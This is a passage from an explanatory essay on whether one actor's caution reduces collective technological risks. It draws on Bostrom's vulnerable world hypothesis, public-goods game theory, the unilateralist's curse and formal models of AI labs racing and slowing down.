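# The limits of unilateral caution against collective technological risks

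## What is a collective technological vulnerability, and why might one actor's caution not help?

Some technologies are dangerous mainly because many people can use them, or because the few who can are rivals. A company, laboratory or government worried about such a technology can exercise unilateral caution, which means slowing down, stopping, keeping a discovery to itself or making its work safer without a matching commitment from anyone else. Whether this lowers the danger depends a good deal on what others then do.

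In 1942, during the American project to build an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations. They indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asked what would have happened if the answer had been less reassuring. Suppose the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of ending all life, and settling the matter would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they would also have feared that Germany had its own bomb project and that Hitler would not stop for a 1 per cent risk. They might well have gone ahead, because if they had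 stopped while Germany carried on, the world would have faced the same risk and Nazi Germany would have had the only bomb.

The fear is enough to produce this result even if it is mistaken. Bostrom mentions in a note that, according to Hitler's armaments minister Albert Speer, Werner Heisenberg seems to have discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler, and that the prospect may have made Hitler less enthusiastic about the bomb.

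### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he puts down to luck, and nobody can put a ball back. He later adds that it would be more realistic to picture many prospectors reaching into the urn. In that case, one prospector's caution might not help, because the others could still draw a black ball.

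The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is his name for the present world order, and it has three features:

- States have limited means of preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns.
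- The world has limited means of global governance. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many actors care a great deal about money, power, status or convenience, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. This threshold is lower than extinction but still very high. Both world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the world's population, and world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression.

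Bostrom leaves open whether the urn holds a black ball, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it holds none. Readers who doubt the hypothesis can still use his analysis of incentives, because the same incentives apply to technologies that would do far less damage.

### Four types of vulnerability

In a **Type-0** vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk that leads to devastation by accident. Bostrom's example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment sets off a process that destroys the planet by converting ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter. Physicists' analyses give this a negligible chance, but analyses can contain mistakes. Before the American Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because one of the bomb's two lithium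 isotopes, which they had assumed would contribute nothing, contributed more than the other.

Bostrom counts a vulnerability as Type-0 only if the disaster would come from bad luck, meaning that the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had all been properly coordinated. The case of the bomb-makers and their 1 per cent risk does not clearly qualify, because a coordinated world might have waited the ten years.

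A **Type-1** vulnerability exists when mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would want to cause it, will make devastation extremely likely. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In the "easy nukes" scenario, a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would be enough. Few people would want to blow up a city, but among billions there would plausibly be hundreds. Greater destructiveness can make up for less ease, and vice versa. Civilisation might well survive if a five-person team needed a year to produce one small bomb, but probably not if the same team could use that year to produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

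In a **Type-2a** vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. By the mid-1960s both Cold War superpowers had nuclear forces, notably on submarines, that could survive an attack and strike back, so neither had much to gain from attacking first. In the "safe first strike" scenario, submarines are instead easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so whoever strikes first escapes largely unhurt. Bostrom and van der Merwe explain in *How vulnerable is the world?* that this could end in war even if neither side wishes to destroy the other, because each knows that the other is afraid and might attack out of fear, and so may strike first itself.

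In a **Type-2b** vulnerability, a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating. This doesn't require a powerful actor. The example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is so sensitive that the emissions of ordinary life raise temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. No driver or electricity user could cause that alone, and none intends it.

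Both Type-2 cases arise from ordinary motives, whereas Type-1 cases depend on rare and extreme ones. The Type-2 cases are *collective* technological vulnerabilities because ordinary incentives lead several actors, together or in rivalry, towards catastrophe.

### How ordinary incentives lead to disaster

Economists call an effect on people other than the decision-maker an externality. Exhaust from a car is one example, because it affects everyone nearby and not only the driver. Bostrom calls the effect a risk externality when it is a chance of disaster rather than a certain harm. The developer of a dangerous technology gets the profit or prestige but exposes the whole world to the risk.

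When a developer has a rival, the two may face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each can either slow down or race. The numbers below rank each developer's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with developer A's rank first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A does better by racing (4 against 3). If B races, A again does better by racing (2 against 1). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by slowing together. Mutual racing is an equilibrium, meaning neither can improve its own result by changing its choice alone. If A alone slows, it moves from its second-worst outcome to its worst, and B still races.

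Some dangerous rivalries have different payoffs. If each side would rather wait than strike when it is sure the other will wait too, then mutual waiting is also an equilibrium, and the obstacle is a lack of trust. One side's visible restraint could then change what the other wants to do, which it could not do in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Much of the disagreement about unilateral caution is about which of these games people are in.

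Bostrom suggests in a note that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could prove to be a real Type-2a case. In unfavourable circumstances, the leading developer would have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. The harm here is a risk of devastating civilisation, as it was for the bomb-makers, and a few powerful actors have a reason to impose that risk although none of them wants the disaster. The classification depends on what the developers would do if they could coordinate. If they would all prefer to wait, the race is Type-2a. If they would go ahead anyway, mistakenly believing that the benefits outweigh the dangers, it is Type-0, and an agreement among them would not help.

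Many people in the industry describe their position in Type-2a terms. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had argued in June that a pause by a single lab would change who leads the field without bringing about the wider deliberation needed. The employees and Anthropic know the industry well, but a company that wants to keep building has an obvious interest in believing that stopping would achieve nothing.

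### What Bostrom claims about caution

Bostrom briefly considers greater caution as one of several possible countermeasures and calls it "a weak and limited strategy". He writes that one actor's greater caution "may not help much" with a Type-2a vulnerability and would do "basically nothing" for Type-1 or Type-2b. It could help with Type-0 if the careful actor is the pivotal one, but only if a rush of incautious actors doesn't get hold of the same technology before something else has made the world safe.

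Bostrom asserts this claim in only a few sentences and a footnote, as part of his larger case for stronger policing and global governance. He does not model it, so the reasons for it have to come from his definitions.

There are strong reasons to doubt that one actor's caution helps against Type-1 vulnerabilities. The danger comes from the few people who want destruction, and someone who holds back out of conscience was never one of them. With Type-2b vulnerabilities, the careful person's contribution to the harm was already tiny, and everyone else is as tempted as before. Bostrom guesses that a gain of less than 1 per cent of income might be enough to tempt half the world.

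The case is weaker for Type-2a, and Bostrom words it more softly. There are few actors, so each one matters more. Elsewhere in the same paper, he says it could be very helpful if even a few powerful states became more peace-loving. This doesn't contradict his case, because he is writing there about several states and lasting changes in what they want. Still, it is hard to see why it should matter little if one of two superpowers changed its aims.

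A separate point in the footnote is that appeals for voluntary restraint may not be very effective when the risk-taker gains privately and the world bears the risk. This is a doubt about whether actors will heed such appeals, and it could be right even if their caution would do some good.

### Four forms of caution

Bostrom's sentences treat caution as one thing. In practice it takes several forms, and they fail in different ways.

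An actor can decline to build a technology, as Bostrom recommends in some cases. For example, he advises researchers not to work on laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make nuclear power slightly cheaper but also make bomb material easier to produce. However, others may do the work instead.

An actor can also delay. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that in late 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining, the large first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Bostrom argues that the excuse "if I don't develop it, somebody else will" overlooks each developer's effect on *when* a technology arrives. If a scientist's work made no difference to the date, it would be a waste of effort and the scientist should stop for that reason. Even a shift of a single month could matter, he says, if the technology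 brings a significant risk every month until defences are ready. This fits a little awkwardly with his dismissal of unilateral caution, since a lone developer who slows down causes exactly this kind of delay.

Withholding knowledge is a third form of caution. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, later persuaded some colleagues not to publish on fission. In the "easy nukes" story, however, he cannot convince other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Even if nobody talked, the secret would last only until somebody else made the same discovery.

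Finally, an actor can carry on and spend more on safety. Oppenheimer's calculations were an example, as was Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety-related projects, which Rojas also reported. Bostrom points out that risk assessment lowers a risk only if it leads to some further measure. If Oppenheimer's calculations had shown a serious danger and the test had gone ahead anyway, they would not have protected anyone.

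Rivals can copy safety work, which gives it an advantage over silence or abstention. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), builds his strategy on this. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", other companies adopt the safety methods that a careful company publishes, and they match its good practices because they would otherwise lose recruits to it. If he is right, one actor's caution can change what the others do, a possibility that Bostrom's few sentences leave out. Amodei's evidence is largely his own experience of hiring. After a few candidates chose Anthropic because of one of its practices and told the companies they turned down, those companies became much more interested in that practice. He concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

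## When does one actor's restraint lower the total risk?

One actor's restraint can lower the total risk even if no rival responds to it, by an amount that depends on how the actors' separate actions combine. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good, a benefit people enjoy whether or not they helped provide it, was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the total. For example, the lowest stretch of a dyke around an island determines how well everyone is protected. Under a best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets the total. If several teams are looking for a vaccine, one success is enough for everybody.

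The economist Scott Barrett later sorted global problems in the same way in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Cutting greenhouse gases depends on the total effort of all countries, wiping out a disease depends on the country that does least, and deflecting an asteroid needs only one country to succeed.

Safety from a dangerous technology can follow any of these rules. If a single reckless developer could cause a disaster, restraint is a weakest-link good, because everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. Safety research is closer to a best-shot good, since one team's discovery can protect everyone who adopts it.

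The rules also affect how much people contribute. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall short least under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can rely on others to make up for their own neglect, and most under the best-shot rule, where everyone can wait for somebody else. The experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer 1989) strongly confirmed this. The finding is less encouraging for restraint among developers. In a standard public-good model, a person who contributes less saves only the cost of contributing, but a developer that is less careful than its rivals may also win the market, so it has a much stronger reason to be the weakest link.

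### Independent risks

Suppose ten laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 34.9 per cent, so the total risk is 65.1 per cent. If one laboratory stops, the total falls to 61.3 per cent.

That laboratory has eliminated its own 10 per cent risk, but the world's risk has fallen by only 3.9 percentage points, because in 61.3 per cent of the cases where it would have caused a catastrophe, at least one of the other nine would have caused one anyway. In general, when *n* actors each carry a risk *p*, one actor stopping lowers the total risk by *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). The reduction grows as more of the others stop.

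| Laboratories still running | Total risk | Fall in total risk if one more stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.1% | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 41.0% | 6.6 points |
| 2 | 19.0% | 9.0 points |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0 points |

Each laboratory's restraint makes the next one's more valuable. This is a reason to look for partners, but the first laboratory's restraint is still valuable on its own. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people. Lowering the probability of such a catastrophe by 3.9 percentage points would save more than 45 million lives on average.

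The result depends heavily on assuming that the laboratories' risks are independent. Suppose instead that all ten laboratories plan the same physics experiment, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the laws of nature make it deadly. The total risk is then 10 per cent whether ten laboratories run the experiment or only one does. A single laboratory's withdrawal does not lower the risk unless somebody uses the extra time to discover the danger. The "surprising strangelets" scenario is like this, and so are other Type-0 vulnerabilities where the danger comes from a fact about nature that every developer would encounter. Most real risks probably lie between the two cases, since laboratories share some mistakes but not others.

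If the risk recurs, it is more useful to ask how long restraint delays a catastrophe. The hazard is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If ten laboratories each carry a constant hazard of 1 per cent a year, the average wait for a catastrophe is about ten years. If one of them stops, the average wait rises to about eleven. The extra year could be very valuable if a defence is nearly ready, but it only postpones the disaster if no defence is coming.

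### Risks that depend on the frontier

In other cases, the danger comes mainly from the most advanced capability any developer has reached, known as the frontier. If only the frontier matters, a developer behind it can stop altogether without changing the risk.

A leader can delay the frontier only until the next developer catches up. If a developer with a six-month lead pauses for two months, the frontier is delayed by two months. If it pauses for a year, the frontier is delayed by only six months, because the second developer catches up after six months and keeps advancing. The delay is therefore the length of the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model by at least six weeks could delay the frontier by the full six weeks only if every rival was at least six weeks behind.

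This assumes that the followers continue at the same speed. Some may depend on the leader, for example by copying its published methods, and would slow down when it stopped. The world would then gain more time than the length of the lead. But a rival that suddenly sees a chance of coming first may find it easier to raise money and hire people, and so speed up. It isn't obvious in advance whether the time gained will be more or less than the lead.

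### When others take over the activity

Even if followers don't speed up in general, they may take over the particular work that the restrained actor gave up, which is called displacement. If others take over a fraction *d* of that work at the same level of risk, the total risk falls by only 1 − *d* of the amount the work originally carried, and doesn't fall at all when *d* = 1.

Displacement is hard to measure for dangerous technologies, but economists have estimated it for ordinary goods. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) cites an estimate that if shoppers in the United States bought a million more chickens, farms would raise only about 760,000 more, because the extra demand would raise the price and other shoppers would buy less. Likewise, if some shoppers gave up a million chickens, the price would fall a little and other people would eat more, which would offset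 about a quarter of the reduction.

Climate economists call the equivalent problem carbon leakage. When one country taxes or restricts emissions, some of its factories may move abroad. Its lower demand for fuel also reduces the world price, which encourages other countries to burn more.

The chicken figure doesn't carry over directly to AI or weapons. In a market for an ordinary good, part of one actor's reduction survives because total output isn't fixed. But when several developers compete for one prize, such as being the first to build a certain weapon, others may make up for nearly all of one developer's restraint, because somebody will still win. Even then, the restraint may delay the win.

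The total risk also depends on who takes over the work. Suppose a careful company carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and its careless rival carries 5 per cent, for a total of 6.9 per cent. If the careful company closes and its customers and engineers move to the rival, whose risk then rises to 8 per cent, the closure has raised the total risk. Anthropic argues along these lines that a pause by one lab would only change who leads the field. This may be correct, but the existence of competitors isn't enough to show it, because it depends on how much of the work they would take over and how carefully they would do it.

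### Many small contributions

One reason to doubt that a single person's restraint helps with a Type-2b vulnerability, where huge numbers of people each do slight harm, is displacement. Another is that each person's contribution is so small. Bostrom imagines an action, open to almost everyone, that saves each person who takes it a fraction *X* of their annual income, but whose combined side effects devastate civilisation if half the world's population takes it. At *X* = 0, few people would take it, but he guesses that an *X* of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the world. He says this fits with how little most people give to global charity, although he allows that people might sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a harm than to do good.

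Suppose people became much more altruistic, so that it took a gain of 2 per cent rather than 1 per cent to tempt half of them. This would prevent the disaster only if the gain from the technology were between 1 and 2 per cent.

This shows that even a large change in public morality might fail, but not what one person's restraint achieves. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, takes up that question in defence of consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. He imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases make no difference, but one in every 25 causes the farm to raise 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer. On average, that is one chicken per purchase, the same as if the butcher ordered the birds one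 at a time.

More generally, suppose *n* people act, one of them unknowingly triggers a total harm *B*, and each is equally likely to be that person. Each act has only a 1/*n* chance of triggering the harm, but would cause all of it, so its expected harm is *B*/*n*, the average share. If the people split a combined benefit *g* equally, each gains *g*/*n*. So whenever the group does more harm than good (*B* is greater than *g*), each person's act does too, in expectation.

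Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that the chance of triggering the harm is often nowhere near 1 in *n*. His example is a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. For a purchase to cause one extra T-shirt on average, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the sale that takes him past 18,000. Given his sales record, the chance is far lower, so a purchase has almost no expected effect on how many he prints. Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar slack. For instance, shops and wholesalers always have some unsold meat, which absorbs small changes in demand before they reach the farm. Similarly, one vote is very unlikely to matter in an election where one candidate is known to be well ahead.

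Isaacs and colleagues accept that the expected effect of one purchase needn't equal the average effect, but they deny that it is close to zero for chicken. If a million extra purchases lead to 760,000 extra birds, the purchases can't all have a negligible effect. A million purchases spread across the United States in a week would amount to fewer than three per supermarket, so the last buyer faces much the same situation as the first. Slack doesn't always absorb changes in demand. A shop that orders a thousand more chickens than it expects to sell still raises and lowers its orders with its sales.

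They add that nobody knows national consumption precisely enough to be sure it is far from a threshold. In their illustrative calculation, which allows for an uncertainty of around 10 million birds in a total of 9.6 billion, one purchase causes farms to raise at least 0.68 of a chicken on average. Their argument about chickens seems stronger, mainly because they can support it with market data. But Budolfson's general point still holds, because the expected effect of one actor's restraint depends on what people know about the threshold.

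In Bostrom's example, the value of abstaining depends heavily on how many other people are likely to act. The world has 8 billion people, and disaster strikes once 4 billion have taken the tempting action. If the number who take it is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 5 billion, one person has a 1 in 2 billion chance of making the difference. Since the disaster would kill 1.2 billion people, abstaining saves 0.6 of a life on average, which is a large benefit for giving up 1 per cent of a year's income. But if the number is almost certain to be close to 6 billion, abstaining saves practically nobody.

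Bostrom's definition of a vulnerability covers technologies that lead to devastation by default. If disaster is nearly certain, far more people will usually take the action than are needed to cause it, so he is probably right that one person's caution would do "basically nothing" where there is a single threshold. His claim is weaker where the damage keeps growing with each contribution, as it broadly does with global warming. A person who emits less prevents a little harm even if total emissions are already far too high. Although this won't save civilisation, it may well be worth the small sacrifice.

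### When one defector is enough

At the other extreme from Type-2b, any one of several actors may be able to bring about the whole outcome. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this is dangerous even if all of them want what is best for everyone. In one of its examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen conclude that this would be a mistake, but the twentieth thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead.

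In their model, a project has a true value *V*, and each actor's estimate of it is *V* plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If *V* is −1, the project is harmful, and an actor goes ahead only if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 15.9 per cent. The probability that at least one of *N* actors goes ahead is 1 − 0.841^*N*, which is about 50 per cent for four actors, 82 per cent for ten and 97 per cent for twenty.

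When any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the decision effectively belongs to the most optimistic of them, whose optimism is likely to be a mistake even if the actors are sensible on average. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. They give the example of the hydrogen bomb's mechanism, which only four governments are thought to have known until the late 1970s. All four kept it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was itself harmful.

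One actor's restraint does little to reduce the curse's risk. If one of the ten actors promises never to go ahead, the probability that somebody does falls from 82 to 79 per cent. Even if nine of them make the promise, the last one still has a 15.9 per cent chance of making the mistake, which is a serious risk. Restraint must therefore be nearly unanimous. The risk is lower if the actors share the same evidence, because their errors are then less independent and each extra actor adds less risk.

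Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could hold a majority vote, for example, or demand a higher estimated value before going ahead. In a version of the model where projects are as likely to be good as bad, the best policy for two actors is to act only if the estimate is above 0.54. For four actors, the threshold rises to 1. But these thresholds are best only if everyone uses them. A cautious actor that adopts one alone prevents only its own mistakes.

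One objection is that people who defied their peers have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be better remembered than unsuccessful ones. They also accept that where people are already too reluctant to act alone, the curse may push them closer to the right amount of independence. This is a good reason not to apply their principle everywhere, but it is weaker when a mistake would be catastrophic and irreversible.

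The curse can also work in reverse and block the agreements on restraint that are meant to solve it. If any one country can stop a treaty by refusing to ratify it, the most sceptical country decides, and the treaty may fail even though it would benefit everyone.

A Type-1 vulnerability is harder still, because the people in the apocalyptic residual aren't trying to do good and won't defer to anyone's vote. Bostrom estimates that even halving their number would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with some future technology would take one attacker or many thousands. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the number required is more than half the original total but no more than all of it. Those values span a factor of two, while the possible values span several factors of ten.

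Restraint can lower the risk more at an early stage, while the technology still requires rare skills or equipment. Bostrom suggests that screening applicants more closely at the few laboratories with the technology could meaningfully reduce the risk for several years. One laboratory or supplier could lower the risk by refusing access, provided the people it turned away couldn't go to a less careful one.

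### What restraint can do for each type

The table below applies these results to Bostrom's four types. It allows for others taking over the abandoned activity, but not for one actor's restraint persuading others to hold back.

| Type | What one actor's restraint can do | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Type-0** (hidden accident risk) | Postpone the accident, or prevent it | The actor would otherwise have gone first, and somebody finds the danger or a defence before others go ahead |
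| **Type-1** (easy mass destruction) | Delay the spread of the technology, but do almost nothing once it is widely available | The actor controls knowledge, materials or equipment that attackers can't get elsewhere |
| **Type-2a** (a few powerful actors) | Remove much of the risk if there are only two or three actors with independent risks, or delay the frontier by at most the actor's lead | Others don't take over most of the activity or carry it out less safely; to delay the frontier, the actor must be in front |
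| **Type-2b** (many slight harms) | Prevent roughly the actor's own small share of the harm | The harm grows with each contribution, or the total might be close to a threshold; others don't take over the activity |

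## How much risk would one AI company remove by slowing down alone?

The calculations so far have mostly held other actors' behaviour fixed. But in a commercial race, each company considers its rivals when choosing its speed, so one company's slowdown may lead the others to slow down too, or to speed up. Much of the later work on this question builds on a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

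In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team values a rival's success as much as its own if *e* is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

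Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se* to it. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams *n* or the enmity *e* between them rises. It rises with μ, because a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

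Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for *e* = 1 and μ = 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a strong team that knows a rival is close behind. More teams usually make the race more dangerous too, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

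All the teams choose their safety at the same time, so none can commit first, but the formulas can show what a commitment would do. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 that know nothing about anyone's capability. Without a commitment, each chooses *s* = 0.5, and the risk is 50 per cent. If one team visibly commits to complete safety, the other does best by raising its safety to about 0.82, because it no longer needs to take as much risk to win. The risk falls to about 12 per cent. Even the committed team is better off, because its chance of building a successful AI rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

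Unilateral caution works well here partly because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Slowing down alone removes less risk if every company's AI can cause one, including those of companies that finish second or third. Gan (2026) gives numbers for such a race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

### Compute and hazard

Gan, an economist, imagines three AI companies, or labs, that each divide their compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among three uses. In the baseline, each lab puts 50 per cent into making its models more powerful (capability research), 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into serving customers. Each lab chooses its capability research share, *x*, once for the whole race. Its safety share stays at 5 per cent, so any compute it takes out of capability research goes to serving customers.

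The race covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab with a research share of 50 per cent finishes in 18 months. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs decide, and the models at the end make research ten times as fast as the models at the start do. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. A lab that halves its research share finishes after 22.1 months, only about four months later, because compute has grown further by the time it reaches the later stages.

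The hazard at each lab has two sources. One is the danger of having a model of a certain capability in use, *h*, which builds up every month. The other, *k*, is the danger of training a more powerful model, which builds up with each gain in capability, however quickly or slowly the gain comes. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, that reduces both:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

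A year of safety research at the 5 per cent share multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the total hazard over the whole period. Gan uses "catastrophe" mainly to mean a loss of human control over AI. The baseline risk of 75 per cent corresponds to an *H* of 1.39.

A lab that slows down therefore knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to risk at each level. In the baseline, the extra knowledge reduces risk more than the extra exposure adds to it. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only add exposure and so raise the risk.

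### Why a racing lab refuses to wait

If there is no catastrophe, each lab ends up with a business worth *B*, and one lab also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize and every lab's business. A lab that arrives early is more likely to win the prize, but it can still lose because customers can switch to a later model. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 per cent of the time.

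| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of labs | 3 |
| *r* | Discount rate: the fraction of its value that a payoff loses by coming a month later | 0.25% a month |
| κ | Contest sensitivity: each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ | 7.5% a month |
| *B* | Value of each lab's business without the prize | (sets the scale) |
| Π | Value of the prize | 3*B* |
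| π | The prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + *NB*) | 0.5 |
| *V* | Value of a month: the fall in cumulative hazard if every lab finishes a month later | Depends on *x* |

Suppose one lab considers finishing a month later. Its own hazard makes up one *N*th of the total, so its delay lowers the total by only *V*/*N*. In return it gives up a fraction *r* of its expected payoff because the payoff comes later, and a further κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* because its odds of winning the prize get worse. The month is worth accepting only if *V*/*N* is at least as large as these two losses together. Multiplying by *N* gives the condition

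*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. With three labs, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month.

Under a common rule that binds every lab to the same research share, all the labs finish a month later. The total hazard then falls by the full *V*, no lab's odds of winning change, and the only downside is the delay. The condition becomes *V* ≥ *r*, a threshold of 0.25 per cent a month. A racing lab therefore needs 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as the three labs would if they decided jointly.

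In the baseline, the more the labs have already slowed down, the less each further month of delay is worth. They keep slowing down until the value of another month falls to the minimum they require. A racing lab reaches that point almost immediately.

| | Research share | Length of takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving early (κ = 0) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
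| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06 per cent would still give each lab more compute for research than all the compute it started with, because after 69 months of doubling its total would be nearly 2,900 times as large. The common rule is also a fairly modest standard, since it sets the share that would maximise the labs' combined profits and leaves out deaths and any losses outside the industry. The 12-month limit, which leaves the risk at 47 per cent, matters so much because a common rule in one country would probably have to allow for foreign competitors.

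### One lab slows down

If one lab cuts its research to the common-rule share of 0.06 per cent of compute and the other two stay at 50 per cent, the risk falls from 75 to about 61 per cent. The restrained lab's cumulative hazard drops from 1.386 to about 0.06. The average hazard across the three labs is (0.06 + 1.386 + 1.386)/3 = 0.944, which gives a risk of 1 − e^(−0.944), or about 61 per cent. Gan finds that the rivals would respond by cutting their research from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, which lowers the risk to 57 per cent.

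| Restrained lab's research share | Risk if rivals don't respond | Rivals' research share after responding | Risk after they respond | Risk if a common rule set the same share | Part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 61% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 67% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 69% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

About three quarters of the fall from 75 to 57 per cent comes directly from the restrained lab, and the rest comes from its rivals' response. With the milder forms of restraint, that response matters even less.

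Gan rightly concludes that one lab's restraint "achieves much less than a common rule". It would still do an extraordinary amount of good if the baseline were accurate, because one company could lower the probability of a catastrophe by 18 percentage points on its own. The 27 per cent figure looks low partly because it measures probabilities when the risk is very high. One lab's restraint removes about 41 per cent of the cumulative hazard that the common rule would remove, but much of this doesn't show up in the probability because the three labs' risks overlap.

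The restrained lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1 per cent. Gan's payoff formula implies that its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth, even after allowing for the lower risk of catastrophe, while each rival's would more than double. A common rule would more than triple the payoff of all three labs, but no lab can achieve this alone.

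### Will rivals slow down or speed up?

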